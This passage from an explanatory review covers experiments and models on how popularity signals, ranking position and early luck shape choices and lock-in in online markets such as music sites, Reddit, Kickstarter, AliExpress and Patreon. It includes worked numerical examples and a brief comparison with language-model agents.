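Here v_i is the visibility of the song's current position, A_i is the appeal of its title and band name, and D_i is its number of downloads so far. Multiplying A_i by the constant α converts appeal into an equivalent number of downloads. In the second step, the listener downloads the song with a fixed probability q_i, which is the song's conversion rate. Krumme and colleagues call this the song's quality. They use "appeal" only for the attraction of the title, whereas Salganik and Watts use it for a song's overall success among independent listeners.

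In a hypothetical example, songs A, B and C have 40, 20 and 10 downloads, and their titles are worth another 30, 20 and 30, for totals of 70, 40 and 40. The site ranks them by downloads, and the three positions have visibilities of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Multiplying each total by its song's visibility gives 70, 20 and 10, which add up to 100, so the next listener tries A with probability 70%, B with 20% and C with 10%. If the conversion rates are 30% for A, 40% for B and 60% for C, and the order and counts stay fixed for the next 100 tries, A gains 21 downloads on average, B gains 8 and C gains 6.

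The table compares this result with what would happen if the site hid the counts, made all positions equally visible, or did both.

| Display | Downloads of A | Downloads of B | Downloads of C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts hidden, positions equal | 11.3 | 10.0 | 22.5 | 43.8 |
| Counts shown, positions equal | 14.0 | 10.7 | 16.0 | 40.7 |
| Counts hidden, positions unequal | 18.9 | 8.4 | 9.5 | 36.8 |
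| Counts shown, positions unequal | 21.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 35.0 |

The best song, C, gets the most downloads when the positions are equal, but the worst, A, gets the most when they are unequal. Total downloads fall by a fifth from the first row to the last because listeners use more of their tries on a song they are less likely to want. But in every row, 60% of the people who try C download it, so its conversion rate still shows how good it is.

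To fit the model, Krumme and colleagues estimated visibility from the clicks of independent listeners, who saw the songs in random order. In the single column, these listeners clicked most on songs near the top, with a small rise for the last song. The researchers then chose the value of α that best matched each experiment. For the sorted list, the model produced a Gini coefficient of 0.52 and an unpredictability of 0.012, close to the 0.51 and 0.0127 in the data. The fit was a little worse for the unsorted grid.

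The best value of α was 900 for the grid and 200 for the sorted column. If the appeals of the 48 songs are shares that add up to 1, the average title was worth about 19 downloads in the grid and 4 in the column. The average song finished with about 21 downloads, so titles in the grid still mattered almost as much as counts at the end, while counts overtook titles early in the column.

The feedback in this model also carries some information about quality, because listeners who try a better song are more likely to download it. When Krumme and colleagues extended the simulated sorted market from 2,500 tries to 100,000, the share of tries that led to a download rose from 39% to 51%. Listeners were finding better songs, although inequality also rose and the outcome was still fairly unpredictable.

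The assumption that counts do not affect judgement has weaker support. Krumme and colleagues found that the appeal of a song's title was almost unrelated to its conversion rate, and they concluded that social influence affected only what people tried. But those figures come from the independent group, where nobody saw a count, so they cannot show whether counts change judgement. The model's good fit is better evidence, though a model in which counts slightly raised conversion rates might fit just as well. Salganik and Watts's experiment with an inverted chart weakly suggests such an effect. The false counts steered people toward less popular songs, yet these people downloaded a slightly larger share of the songs they tried than independent listeners did. But they also tried fewer songs, and may have picked the ones they expected to like.

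If the model is right, a site can estimate quality from its own records. Abeliuk and colleagues simulated a market with 50 songs and 20,000 tries, and estimated each song's quality by dividing downloads by tries, starting from ten test listeners per song. The estimates soon came close to the true values under every ranking they tested. Quality takes longer to estimate for songs that few people try. After the 100 tries in the example, the standard error of the conversion rate would be about 15 percentage points for C, which had 10 tries, and 5 for A, which had 70. The simulation also fixes each song's quality in advance, so it doesn't test whether real listeners' judgements are independent of the counts.

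### How much position and counts affect attention

Hogg and Lerman (2015), in *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, measured the effects of position, counts and content in one set of experiments. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, 12 cents each to look through 100 science stories and recommend the ones that reported important topics. A control group saw the stories in random order without vote counts. From this group's votes, Hogg and Lerman estimated how likely people were to view each position and how likely they were to vote for each story once they viewed it. A story at the top received about five times as much attention as one in the middle.

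Other groups also saw how many earlier participants had voted for each story. Hogg and Lerman compared the votes in these groups with the number they would expect for the same stories in the same positions without counts. Relative to this expected number, stories with counts in the top quarter of the range received about twice as many votes as those in the bottom quarter. The average appeal of the top quarter of stories was three times that of the bottom quarter, and the most visible quarter of positions was four times as visible as the least visible quarter. Hogg and Lerman conclude that counts matter about half as much as position and content. The estimate for counts is imprecise because few stories had a high count. The count was in the top quarter of the range on only 165 of about 81,000 occasions when a participant saw a story with its count.

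Position also mattered in a test with real Reddit posts, but upvote and comment counts had no clear effect. In *The Ranking Effect* (2025), Chan, Saha and colleagues showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of the site's popular feed, each with ten posts. They rotated the posts so that different people saw the same post in different positions, and hid these counts from roughly half the participants. Each person looked at three feeds and picked one to three posts from each to read further.

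The odds that a participant picked a post were about 40% lower in positions 6 to 10 than at the top. A change in odds can sound larger than the corresponding change in probability. The published totals imply that participants picked the top post 36% of the time and a post in the lower half 23% of the time. Only 4.6% of participants gave position as a reason for their choices, while 94% gave the content.

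Showing the counts did not clearly change which posts people picked, nor did it strengthen the effect of position. But the estimates are consistent with a moderate effect. Each additional 1,000 upvotes raised the odds of a post being picked by an estimated 0.3%, with a 95% interval from −0.6% to 1.2%. At the upper limit, a post with 20,000 more upvotes than its neighbour would have odds more than a quarter higher. Chan and colleagues point out that most of the posts already had tens of thousands of upvotes, so readers may have learned little from the exact number. The posts also covered very different subjects, and people could easily choose by topic.

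The participants then rated some of the posts for relevance, quality and whether they seemed misleading. Neither position nor counts had a detectable effect on these ratings, which suggests that a high position attracts attention without improving people's opinion of a post. However, they rated each post in a pop-up window that covered the rest of the feed, so they could no longer see its position. They also saw only a screenshot, not the full article or video.

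Position effects are larger when there are too many items to look through. In a study for the UK government, *Testing the impact of algorithmic rankings on consumer choice*, Human and Jones (2024) built an imitation online shop with 432 pairs of headphones, 15 to a page. They asked 8,009 people about their preferences and budgets, and used the answers to find each person's best match. When the shop listed the headphones in random order, 67% of shoppers who picked a pair chose one from the first page, which held only 3.5% of the products. Just 2.6% chose their best match, compared with 19% when the shop put the best matches first.

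Most people who missed their best match under random order had overlooked it rather than rejected it. When Human and Jones showed it to them afterwards, about two thirds said they would switch. Among people who missed their best match even though the shop had listed the best matches first, about half said they would. Some people's reluctance to switch also shows that the scores captured their tastes only roughly.

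Position also affected how much people spent. Half of the headphones in the shop were copies of the other half, priced 20% higher. When the ranking took preferences into account but favoured the expensive copies, shoppers spent an average of £7.96 more than their best match cost, compared with £3.41 more when the best matches came first. The purchases were hypothetical, so people may have searched less carefully than they would with their own money.

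The shop did not display sales figures or reviews, so these results concern position alone. Human and Jones also tested two labels on the products in positions 1, 2 and 5. A "sponsored" label reduced the share of shoppers who chose one of these products from 38% to 30%, and a label marking the product as the shop's own recommendation made no significant difference. A label therefore does not automatically make a product more attractive, although neither label showed what other customers had bought.

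### When a score changes the verdict

*Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) describes the best-known evidence that visible scores affect judgement, an experiment on a news site similar to Reddit. According to MIT News, it lasted five months and covered 101,281 comments. The researchers randomly gave new comments one positive vote, one negative vote or no vote. A planted positive vote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote for the comment and raised its final score by 25% on average. A planted negative vote attracted more negative votes, but also extra positive votes that cancelled them out.

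A score can rise without anyone changing their mind. Planted positive and negative votes both led more people to vote, and users of the site tended to vote positively. Suppose four votes out of five are positive. Ten votes then give a score of 8 − 2 = 6, and fifteen give 12 − 3 = 9, so the score rises by half with no change in opinion. *Social influence bias* attributes the results partly to increased turnout, as does a later review, *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*. Higher turnout would also help explain why the planted negative votes did so little to lower scores, since most of the extra voters they brought in were inclined to be positive.

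Turnout explains only part of the effect. In *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, a short account of the research, Taylor explains that the team could observe the same users over time and found little evidence that the planted votes attracted a different kind of voter, such as people who only ever vote positively. But the share of positive votes did change within groups of users. Taylor concludes that a change of opinion accounts for at least a significant part of the effect.

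The effect also varied by subject. MIT News reports that positive votes led to more positive votes on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on stories about economics, IT, general news or "fun". Nobody has a good explanation for this pattern, though the economist Matthew Jackson suggested to MIT News that it might depend on how subjective or emotional the subject is.

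A similar experiment on Reddit itself is harder to interpret. Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit* reports that Maria Glenski and Tim Weninger cast random votes on some of 93,019 new posts and found that a single vote had a large effect on the final score. But Reddit uses votes to rank posts, so an early vote can also lead more people to see a post. The final score therefore combines the effects on attention and judgement.

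Hogg and Lerman could look at judgement more directly because about a quarter of their participants opened at least one story to read it in full. Readers recommended 50% of the stories they opened when they saw no vote counts and 66% when they did. Part of this increase could have come from a change in which stories people opened, so Hogg and Lerman also compared the figures for each story. They found that most stories were recommended by a larger share of their readers when counts were visible. On average, stories with counts below the median were recommended by 65% of their readers, and those with counts above it by 75%.

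This comparison uses the same story but does not control for which readers opened it. Among participants who opened at least one story, those who saw counts opened 2.5 on average, compared with 4.3 for those who did not. More selective readers might open only the stories they already expect to recommend, which would raise the figures even if the counts had no effect on their opinions. The difference between stories with low and high counts is harder to explain this way, because all those readers could see counts.

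### Ten songs and real money

Popularity signals had no detectable effect on which songs people bought in the ten-song laboratory study mentioned earlier, which Antenore, Panconesi and Terolli describe in *Songs of a Future Past*. The 1,107 participants, nearly all university students, could listen to American hits from the 1960s that few of them knew. The researchers gave each participant a budget of 1.98 euros, enough for two songs at 0.99 euros each, and used it to buy the participant's choices from an online store.

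A control group saw the ten songs in a grid, in random order. Other groups saw the same grid with star ratings or download counts, or received a recommendation after their first purchase. The stars and counts were based on the control group's purchases and stayed the same throughout, so the experiment had no feedback loop. None of these signals significantly changed the songs' shares of downloads. The download counts raised the average number of plays per person from 13.0 to 14.6, but the extra plays did not go mainly to the popular songs.

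Another group of 108 people saw the songs in a list, with the control group's favourites at the top. Only three songs fitted on the screen, so participants had to scroll to see the rest. Every song's share of plays differed significantly from its share in the control group, and the top two songs together accounted for 45% of downloads. But inequality in downloads was not significantly higher than in the control group. The list combined scrolling with a popularity ranking and download counts, so we cannot tell how much each contributed.

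Download counts could have had a small effect in the grid that the study did not detect. The researchers tested each song separately and used a strict threshold for significance. By a rough calculation, a song with 10% of downloads in the control group would have needed about 16% in the group with download counts for the difference to be significant. In a live market with feedback, a smaller effect could accumulate.

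Position mattered even in the grid, where all ten songs were on the screen. A song in the first slot got up to 5% more downloads than songs in other slots. *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking* (2020) models a simpler case, in which people choose the better of two answers shown in random order. Its model fits their choices closely, and one of its two parameters represents a preference for the first answer. A position effect can therefore persist even when people have seen every option, which the two-stage model does not allow for.

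### Why the experiments disagree

Differences in how many of the items people examined explain much of the apparent conflict. The teenagers in Music Lab's influence worlds tried an average of 3.5 songs out of 48, so anything that affected which songs they tried could greatly change the results. In the ten-song market, participants played songs about 13 times and spent around 17 minutes on the site. Each song in the grid received close to a tenth of the plays, so the signals could do little to redirect attention. Antenore and colleagues similarly argue that people turn to mental shortcuts when exploring all the options takes too much effort.

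Scores changed people's verdicts on comments and science stories but apparently not on songs, perhaps because the participants were answering different questions. Someone who buys a song is choosing it for their own use. Hogg and Lerman asked people to identify important scientific topics, and a reader who is not a scientist might reasonably treat other people's votes as evidence of importance. On the news site, a vote also changed a public score, so users who thought a comment deserved a better score could vote to correct it. This fits the response to the planted negative votes. The explanation remains a conjecture because none of these experiments varied the purpose of the choice while keeping the items the same.

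Even where counts affect judgement, the distortion may be much smaller than the distortion of attention. In Hogg and Lerman's data, the most visible quarter of positions received about four times as much attention as the least visible quarter. A vote count above the median rather than below it raised the share of readers who recommended a story from 65% to 75%, a factor of about 1.15. The two comparisons are not exactly equivalent, but they suggest that a conversion rate, though still biased, would be a much better guide to quality than a raw vote total.

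A site can calculate that rate only if it knows who tried the item. Chan and colleagues cite an earlier finding that Reddit users vote on 73% of posts without first reading the content. In these cases, users react to the headline and whatever else is on the screen, including the score, and the site has no record of readers to divide the votes by.

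## Whether an undeserved lead lasts

An item of lower independent quality may get ahead by luck and then keep its lead indefinitely because it is ahead, which is called lock-in. The market is self-correcting if the lead instead shrinks as enough people choose the better item.

### The condition for lock-in

In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt (2019) gives a condition that an undeserved lead must meet to last. The worse of two items can keep its majority only if the next person chooses it with a probability at least equal to its share of past choices. If it has 80% of past choices and the next person chooses it with probability 70%, its share falls on average, even though most people still choose it.

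In van de Rijt's example, only 15% of people would choose A on their own, but by chance 95% of the first group chose it. The second group gives equal weight to its own tastes and the first group's choices, so 55% of its members pick A, halfway between 15% and 95%. If the groups are the same size, A's share of all choices drops to 75%, and 45% of the third group picks it, halfway between 15% and 75%. The table shows the same calculation for later groups.

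| Group | A's share of all earlier choices | Share of this group that chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 95% | 55% |
| Third | 75% | 45% |
| Fourth | 65% | 40% |
| Fifth | 59% | 37% |
| Sixth | 54% | 35% |
| Seventh | 51% | 33% |

After the seventh group, A has just under 49% of all choices and B leads. Most people have been choosing B since the third group, but B takes longer to overtake A overall because the total still includes the first group's choices.

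An undeserved lead also decays when people average their own tastes with an option's past share. Let q be the share of people who would choose option A on their own, x its share of past choices, and w the weight that people give to the past. The next person chooses A with probability (1 − w)q + wx, which differs from x by (1 − w)(q − x). When A is more popular than it deserves (x > q), this difference is negative for any w below 1, so the lead decays. When w = 1, people ignore their own tastes and the process is Pólya's urn, in which any share can last.

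The decay can be slow, however. Under this rule, A's excess share shrinks roughly in proportion to the total number of choices raised to the power −(1 − w). Suppose A starts with 95 of the first 100 choices but deserves only 15%. It loses its majority after about 420 more choices if w is 0.5, and after about 390,000 more if w is 0.9.

### What a top slot changes

In a ranked list, a lead of one download brings the whole benefit of first place, whereas a tiny lead brings only a tiny advantage when people average. Suppose a page lists two items, A and B, and the top slot multiplies the odds that a user chooses the item in it by a fixed factor. If tastes split 15/85 in favour of B, A gets more than half of new choices from the top slot only if that factor is greater than 85/15, or about 5.7. If tastes split 45/55, the factor only has to exceed about 1.2.

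The table shows what happens if the factor is 2. In the last column, both items start with no downloads and the site breaks ties at random.

| Tastes, A/B | Factor A needs to stay on top | A's share of new choices when on top | Chance that A ends up on top for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45/55 | 1.2 | 62% | 36% |
| 40/60 | 1.5 | 57% | 21% |
| 30/70 | 2.3 | 46% | 0 |
| 15/85 | 5.7 | 26% | 0 |

An undeserved lead can therefore easily become permanent when two items are nearly equal, but not when they clearly differ. With a 45/55 split, a one-download lead for A has a 39% chance of lasting forever, compared with 59% for the same lead held by B. With a 30/70 split, B always wins in the end, and the top slot raises its share of new choices from 70% to 82%. Van de Rijt, following earlier sociologists, calls this exaggeration "weak" social construction, because popularity inflates the difference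 between two items but keeps them in the right order.

Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2024) prove a more general result in *The marginal majority effect*. They define d as the gap between the two items' chances when both are equally popular, and M as the jump in A's chance when it moves from just behind B to just ahead. If M is larger than d, lock-in on the worse item is possible. In the 45/55 example, A's chance jumps from 29% to 62%, so M is 33 percentage points and d is 9. With a 15/85 split, M is 18 points and d is 66.

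An undeserved lead can be easier to overturn in a long list than on a page with two slots. As van de Rijt points out, neighbouring places in a sorted list get nearly equal attention, so a good song can overtake the one just above it. Suppose each position in a list of 48 gets 10% less attention than the one above. The top then gets about 140 times as much attention as the bottom. But an item that people choose 20% more often than its rivals once they see it collects 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 times as many choices as the item above it. It can therefore climb from last place to first, one position at a time, if the list lasts long enough. An item can't climb this way on a page with a single featured product and a sharp drop in attention below it.

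### False leads in earlier experiments

Van de Rijt reexamined published experiments that had made an option look popular when it was no better than the alternative, or worse. All of them had found that people followed the crowd. Van de Rijt asked whether they followed it closely enough to sustain the option's lead.

| Choice | Popular option's share of past choices | Its share of the next choices |
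|---|---|---|
| Which line matches, when everyone else answers wrongly | 100% | 37% |
| The same, when one other person answers correctly | 87.5% | 9% |
| Which of two urns a ball came from | 90% | 77% |
| The same, with a smaller wrong majority | 64% | 57% |
| Two petitions, one with over a million signatures and one with under 100 | 99% | 52% |
| Two glasses of the same wine | 100% | 66% |
| A wine tainted with vinegar against an untainted one | 88% | 17% |

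The top two rows come from Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s. Even when everyone else gave the wrong answer, participants gave it only 37% of the time, so an error could not have lasted along a chain of such people, though the experiments are often cited as proof that people will agree with an obvious falsehood. In the urn experiment, which paid for correct guesses, economic theory predicted that people would ignore their own evidence and copy a long run of identical guesses, but they copied less than predicted and the wrong majorities shrank.

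If greater popularity never makes people less likely to choose an option, then the wrong line, which 37% chose at full popularity, could never hold a majority. The urn figures exclude only stable wrong majorities of 57% to 64% and 77% to 90%, so one of 70% remains possible. Van de Rijt acknowledges that none of these experiments ran long enough to settle at a final share.

Van de Rijt split the downloads in each of Music Lab's influence worlds into an earlier and a later half and compared the songs' ranks in each half with their ranks in the independent group. The correlation rose from the earlier half to the later in 15 of the 16 worlds. When songs appeared in random order, it rose from an average of 0.63 to 0.78, almost the 0.79 that a sample of independent downloads of the same size would reach. In the worlds with a sorted list, it rose from 0.57 to 0.66, short of the corresponding 0.75.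 Van de Rijt describes the correction as close to completion, which fits the unsorted worlds better than the sorted ones. Even after Salganik and Watts inverted the chart, the better song gained on the worse one in every pair where the swap had favoured the worse song.

### Seven head starts of 93%

To test whether people would eventually correct an undeserved lead, van de Rijt recruited 5,068 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked them to choose between two options seven times. The pairs included wallpaper designs, pieces of music, environmental proposals and film stars running for president. Van de Rijt deliberately picked options that were close in popularity. In a control group that saw no counts, between 31% and 41% chose the less popular option, depending on the pair.

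Most of the other participants saw counts that started with a false lead for the worse option. It was shown with at least 100 choices and the better option with nine or fewer, which gave the worse option about 93% of the total. The first 100 people chose the worse option about half the time. The next 100 chose it somewhat less often, and in all seven pairs, most of the people after that chose the better option. By the end, the better option had overtaken the worse one everywhere it had started behind. Over the whole experiment, the worse option's share of real choices was within five percentage points of its share in the control group.

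However, participants always saw both options on the screen and could choose the unpopular one as easily as the popular one. Access was similarly open in the experiments that van de Rijt reanalysed, except that people paid uneven attention to the items in a sorted list. These results therefore show how far people follow a crowd when they can easily see the alternative.

In a further version of the experiment, van de Rijt did restrict access, by letting each new person choose only from what two randomly drawn predecessors had chosen. If both had chosen A, the computer recorded another choice of A without asking anyone. When A has 93% of past choices, both predecessors chose it in 86% of draws, and only 13% of draws include both options. Suppose 40% of the people offered both options pick A. A's lead then still shrinks, but very slowly, because the next recorded choice has a 92% chance of being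 A, compared with 40% if everyone could see both options.

Under this rule, A's share grows whenever more than half of the people with a real choice pick A, and then B gradually disappears from view. More than half picked the worse option in two of the seven pairs, the election (54%) and the environmental proposals (55%). With 550 choices per pair, the standard error is about two percentage points, so the election result is not clearly above half. Van de Rijt concludes that we should look for the origins of lock-in mainly in barriers that keep people from trying less popular options, and much less in an urge to follow others.

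### Random gifts on working websites

The head starts in these experiments were far larger than most lucky breaks. In 2014, van de Rijt, Soong Moon Kang, Michael Restivo and Akshay Patil published field experiments that gave small successes to randomly chosen people on four websites. The sociologist Kieran Healy quotes their main results. On the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, the researchers donated to 100 of 200 new projects that had no funding. Other people then gave to 70% of these projects, compared with 39% of the rest. The projects that received the researchers' donations averaged 2.49 later donations, compared with 1.11 for the others.

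On Epinions, a product review site, the team selected 305 new reviews that it judged very helpful and gave a random subset of them a "very helpful" rating. Two weeks later, the reviews it had rated had an average of 14.9 positive ratings from other users, compared with 11.4 for the rest. On Wikipedia, the team gave an award to some of 521 highly productive editors, and those editors later received more awards from fellow editors than the rest did. On the petition site Change.org, the team added 12 signatures to 100 of 200 petitions. Those petitions gained an average of 2.32 further signatures, compared with 1.74 for the other 100, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.079).

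Because the gifts were random, differences in merit cannot explain these results, so success did cause further success. Larger gifts added little, however. In a second Kickstarter trial, 32% of projects without a gift attracted a donor, compared with 74% of those given one donation and 87% of those given four. The difference between one and four donations was not statistically significant. Van de Rijt adds that the gifts made no difference to how many projects reached their funding goal. On Epinions, reviews given four positive ratings later earned slightly fewer than reviews given one.

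The Change.org result was ambiguous, so van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues ran a larger version (*Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, 2016). They wrote 400 similar petitions about economic inequality, one for each combination of 50 US states, four tax policies and two styles of argument. Volunteers who supported the petitions provided 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures at the start. These numbers were all too low to put a petition on the site's "Popular" list, so any effect had to come from people seeing the count.

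Many of the later signatures came from a few enthusiasts, one of whom signed 321 of the petitions. When everyone who signed more than one petition is excluded, the average number of signatures gained rose with the number of initial signatures, from 0.47 to 0.51, 0.62 and 0.81. The trend is statistically significant, but it takes about 150 initial signatures to attract one more. The effect is no longer significant when the repeat signers are included.

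Van de Rijt and colleagues conclude that an effect this small could not matter much even for far more popular petitions, but that may go too far. The petitions attracted very few signatures in any case, and the largest gift raised the number from one-time signers by about 70%. A similar percentage increase would be substantial on a page with thousands of visitors. Still, starting with 59 signatures instead of 5 is nearly a twelvefold advantage, so even in proportional terms, most of the initial gap disappears among later signers.

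### When wrong majorities persist

Lock-in can also occur when people can see both options. Vincenz Frey and van de Rijt tested this in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* (2021). Groups of 10 to 14 people answered 30 factual questions with two possible answers, on subjects such as geometry, history and art. People either answered independently or answered in turn after seeing how many had already chosen each answer.

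On the 25 questions that most independent participants got right, the majority was correct in 179 of 200 cases when people answered independently and in 160 when they could see earlier answers. Yet seeing those answers made individuals more accurate. This can happen because copying makes answers within a group more alike, whether they are right or wrong. For example, if 90% of people are right in 80 groups and 90% are wrong in 20 other equal-sized groups, 74% of all individual answers are correct, but 20% of majorities are wrong. If each person instead had an independent 60% chance of being right, only about 2% of groups of 101 would have a wrong majority.

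Frey and van de Rijt then tested online groups of 100 people. The European University Institute reports in *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* (2020) that early mistakes on easy questions eventually disappeared, while early wrong majorities on difficult questions lasted through all 100 answers. People also relied more on earlier answers as these accumulated. The researchers estimate that the odds of a correct answer were about 11 times as high when all earlier answers were correct as when all were wrong among the first 50 people, and about 42 times as high among the last 50.

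In their theoretical model, difficulty and influence together determine whether a wrong majority can last. The table measures the strength of influence as the odds of choosing an answer when the record is unanimously for it, divided by the odds when the record is evenly split. Each cell gives the size of the wrong majority that can last, if any.

| Share who answer wrongly on their own | Factor of 12 | Factor of 20 | Factor of 55 |
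|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 84% | 92% | 97% |
| 40% | None | 81% | 96% |
| 30% | None | None | 93% |
| 20% | None | None | None |

Simple averaging can't produce these lasting majorities, because they require people to respond to a majority more than in proportion to its size, at least over part of the range. In *How Social Influence Shapes Collective Intelligence in Binary Choices*, Yang and Grenier model this response by replacing the past share x with x² ÷ (x² + (1 − x)²), which turns 75% into 90%. Suppose people give this figure a weight of 70%, and 45% of them would choose the worse option on their own. If 75% of past choices were for the worse option, the next person chooses it with probability 0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 90% = 76.5%, so the lead grows. If only 15% would choose it on their own, the probability is 67.5%, and the lead shrinks. Yang and Grenier also reanalysed four experiments and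 found that in some of them, groups facing the same kind of difficult question split into mostly right and mostly wrong groups.

Gelastopoulos and colleagues find an effect closer to that of a top slot in data from three experiments, including those of van de Rijt and of Frey and van de Rijt. When an option's share of past choices rose from just below half to just above, people's chance of choosing it sometimes jumped, even though the experiments did not emphasise which option was ahead. Lock-in occurred whenever the jump was large enough to outweigh the difference in quality, and rarely otherwise. A bare count can therefore act somewhat like a ranking if people look mainly at which option is ahead.

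Language models seem to correct an undeserved lead less reliably than people do. When Hashemi and colleagues applied van de Rijt's test to their 13 models, the match between popularity and independent quality rose in some worlds and fell in others, and with a sorted list the average change was close to zero. When the counts were hidden, most of the models picked titles almost evenly from all parts of the list, so the counts probably did more than the positions to keep the wrong songs ahead. Early leads faded more among agents that chose scientific papers to read. In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (2026), a paper that was ten percentage points more popular than expected in a community's first ten visits was about three points more popular in the next 90.

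### Which reading fits a ranked market

Van de Rijt's 2019 experiment supports the view that people resist the crowd enough to undo almost any false lead, while later experiments suggest that some false leads never go away. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the closest pair in the 2019 experiment split about 41/59 and the lasting errors in the later ones occurred on harder questions. The 2019 experiment did not test a 49/51 split, where a much smaller jump would be enough for lock-in. It is good evidence that popularity alone cannot keep a clearly worse item on top, but weak evidence about items that are nearly equal.

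Online rankings usually fall between van de Rijt's two designs, because unpopular items are still on the site but few users scroll far enough to see them. An undeserved lead should therefore last more often than when both options are on the screen, but less often than when popularity alone decides what people can choose. If two items differ little in quality, chance may well decide their order permanently, but a much better item should recover unless the top slot gets several times as much attention as the next.

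Many items also stop attracting attention before an undeserved lead can fade. The Change.org petitions had almost stopped gaining signatures within two weeks. If people choose halfway between their own tastes and an item's past share of choices, the total number of choices must quadruple to halve an undeserved excess. A petition or news story that gets half of its lifetime attention on the first day only doubles its total after that, so its early luck lasts even in a market that would eventually have corrected it.

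## Evidence from working online markets

Songs, sellers and freelancers usually compete for much longer than petitions or news stories, so feedback has more time to enlarge an early lead or to correct it. To measure how much feedback adds to inequality, researchers need cases in which some competitors gained an advantage for reasons unrelated to merit. They have found or created such cases among T-shirt sellers, freelancers, authors and restaurants, but not among online creators, whose earnings are among the most unequal on record.

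### Creators' earnings on Patreon

Patreon is a website where fans pay monthly subscriptions to artists, podcasters and other creators. Strauss, Yang and Mazzucato (2026), in *"Rich-Get-Richer"?*, analysed the earnings of 104,719 creators on the site in March of 2018, 2021 and 2024. Patreon does little to help fans discover creators, so most fans arrive through a link on YouTube, Instagram or a similar site. Strauss and colleagues kept only creators who used one such site, or none, and treated their Patreon earnings as a rough measure of the attention they got there.

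They fitted a power law to earnings above a minimum amount, so that the density of creators who earn x dollars a month is proportional to x^−α. A lower exponent α means more inequality. Of the creators above the minimum, the fraction who earn at least ten times that amount is 10^−(α − 1), or one in ten if α is 2. The table gives the estimates of α for 2024 and what each fitted curve implies.

| Creators' main site | α | Creators per 1,000 who earn 10 times the starting amount | 100 times |
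|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 1.80 | 158 | 25 |
| Instagram | 1.84 | 145 | 21 |
| Twitch | 1.93 | 117 | 14 |
| Facebook | 1.94 | 115 | 13 |
| Patreon only | 2.24 | 58 | 3 |
| Twitter/X | 2.35 | 45 | 2 |

The curve starts at only $26 to $70 a month for most sites, but at $2,114 for Twitter/X. On most sites, the very highest earners make less than the curve predicts. Earnings have become more concentrated among creators from YouTube, Instagram, Twitch and Facebook. Instagram's exponent, for example, fell from about 2.1 in 2021 to 1.84 in 2024.

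Strauss and colleagues link these numbers to attention algorithms through a model close to Price's. With probability γ, a new view goes to a creator picked at random, and otherwise it goes to creators in proportion to the attention they already have. This produces a power law with α = 1 + 1/(1 − γ), so α is 2.35 when γ is 0.26 and falls to 2 when γ is zero. They therefore take exponents near 2 as a sign that attention depends almost entirely on existing popularity. But the model cannot produce an exponent below 2. YouTube's 1.8 would require a γ of −0.25, which is impossible for a probability, so something else must be adding to the inequality on the four most unequal sites.

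One possible explanation is the rate at which viewers become paying fans. Strauss and colleagues write earnings as attention × conversion × revenue per conversion, but observe only the product. Suppose a creator with four times the attention of another also earns twice as much per viewer, perhaps because fans feel closer to a star. Attention with an exponent of 2.35 would then produce earnings with an exponent of 1.9, and earnings on a site like Twitter/X would look like those on Twitch even if both sites allocated attention in the same way.

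The sites also attract different creators. By 2024, 58% of the Twitter/X group made adult content, whose audience may be more willing to pay. Many of the largest earners hide their income, so Strauss and colleagues estimated it from subscriber numbers and other details. The decline in α within sites is harder to attribute to fixed differences between audiences, but the mix of creators also changed over time.

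The design therefore does not support a causal claim about algorithms, and Strauss and colleagues do not make one. They say that separating the causes would require studying creators who switch sites or a sudden outside change to an algorithm. Even then, no one could tell from the shape of the distribution how much of a star's attention came from earlier attention and how much from talent.

### Giving a seller one random order

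AliExpress used to group listings from different sellers that had the same design, so it is possible to compare how well identical-looking items sold. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Search and Information Frictions on Global E-Commerce Platforms*, studied 1,265 listings of children's T-shirts in 133 such groups. In popular groups with more than ten listings, the top listing had about 73% of the sales on average. Shoppers' taste in designs cannot explain that gap, and low prices don't seem to either, because the top listing was the cheapest in its group only 14% of the time.

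Sales also seemed to speed up after the first one. Listings waited 70 to 79 days on average for their first order, then 7 to 15 days for the second and 4 to 6 for the third. Strong feedback could produce this pattern, but a seller who starts advertising could also receive all three orders in quick succession without any of them causing the next. The averages for the second order also leave out listings that sold only one shirt during the six months of data.

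Bai and colleagues isolated the effect of a sale by buying a shirt from 487 listings, chosen at random from 790 with fewer than five orders. They gave each of the 487 a star rating, normally five stars, and also wrote detailed reviews for 228. The extra order led to a small but statistically significant increase in later orders, mostly within the first month. Nearly all of the gain went to a few listings, and most did not grow. The detailed reviews had no detectable effect, probably because few shoppers opened the listings. A later version of the paper, *Stand Out from the Millions* (2022), concludes that the site's existing mechanisms do little to help small sellers.

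A randomly assigned order produced nothing like the acceleration in the sales records, so much of that acceleration probably had other causes. But the experiment cannot show that feedback is weak among the top sellers. The largest listing had 2,362 orders, and if shoppers found listings in exact proportion to past orders, as in Pólya's urn, they would still find a seller with one order far less often. Adding one purchase can test whether a first sale is enough to establish a new seller, which it usually isn't, but it cannot test how thousands of accumulated sales affect the leading seller.

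### Workers and sellers without a record

A first success seems to matter more to freelancers, whose ability employers can hardly judge in advance. For *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (2014), Amanda Pallais hired 952 randomly selected workers on oDesk, a freelance marketplace later renamed Upwork, and gave them public evaluations, some detailed and others coarse. These workers did substantially better in their later job searches than similar workers who had not been hired. Because the selection was random, greater initial ability cannot explain the difference.

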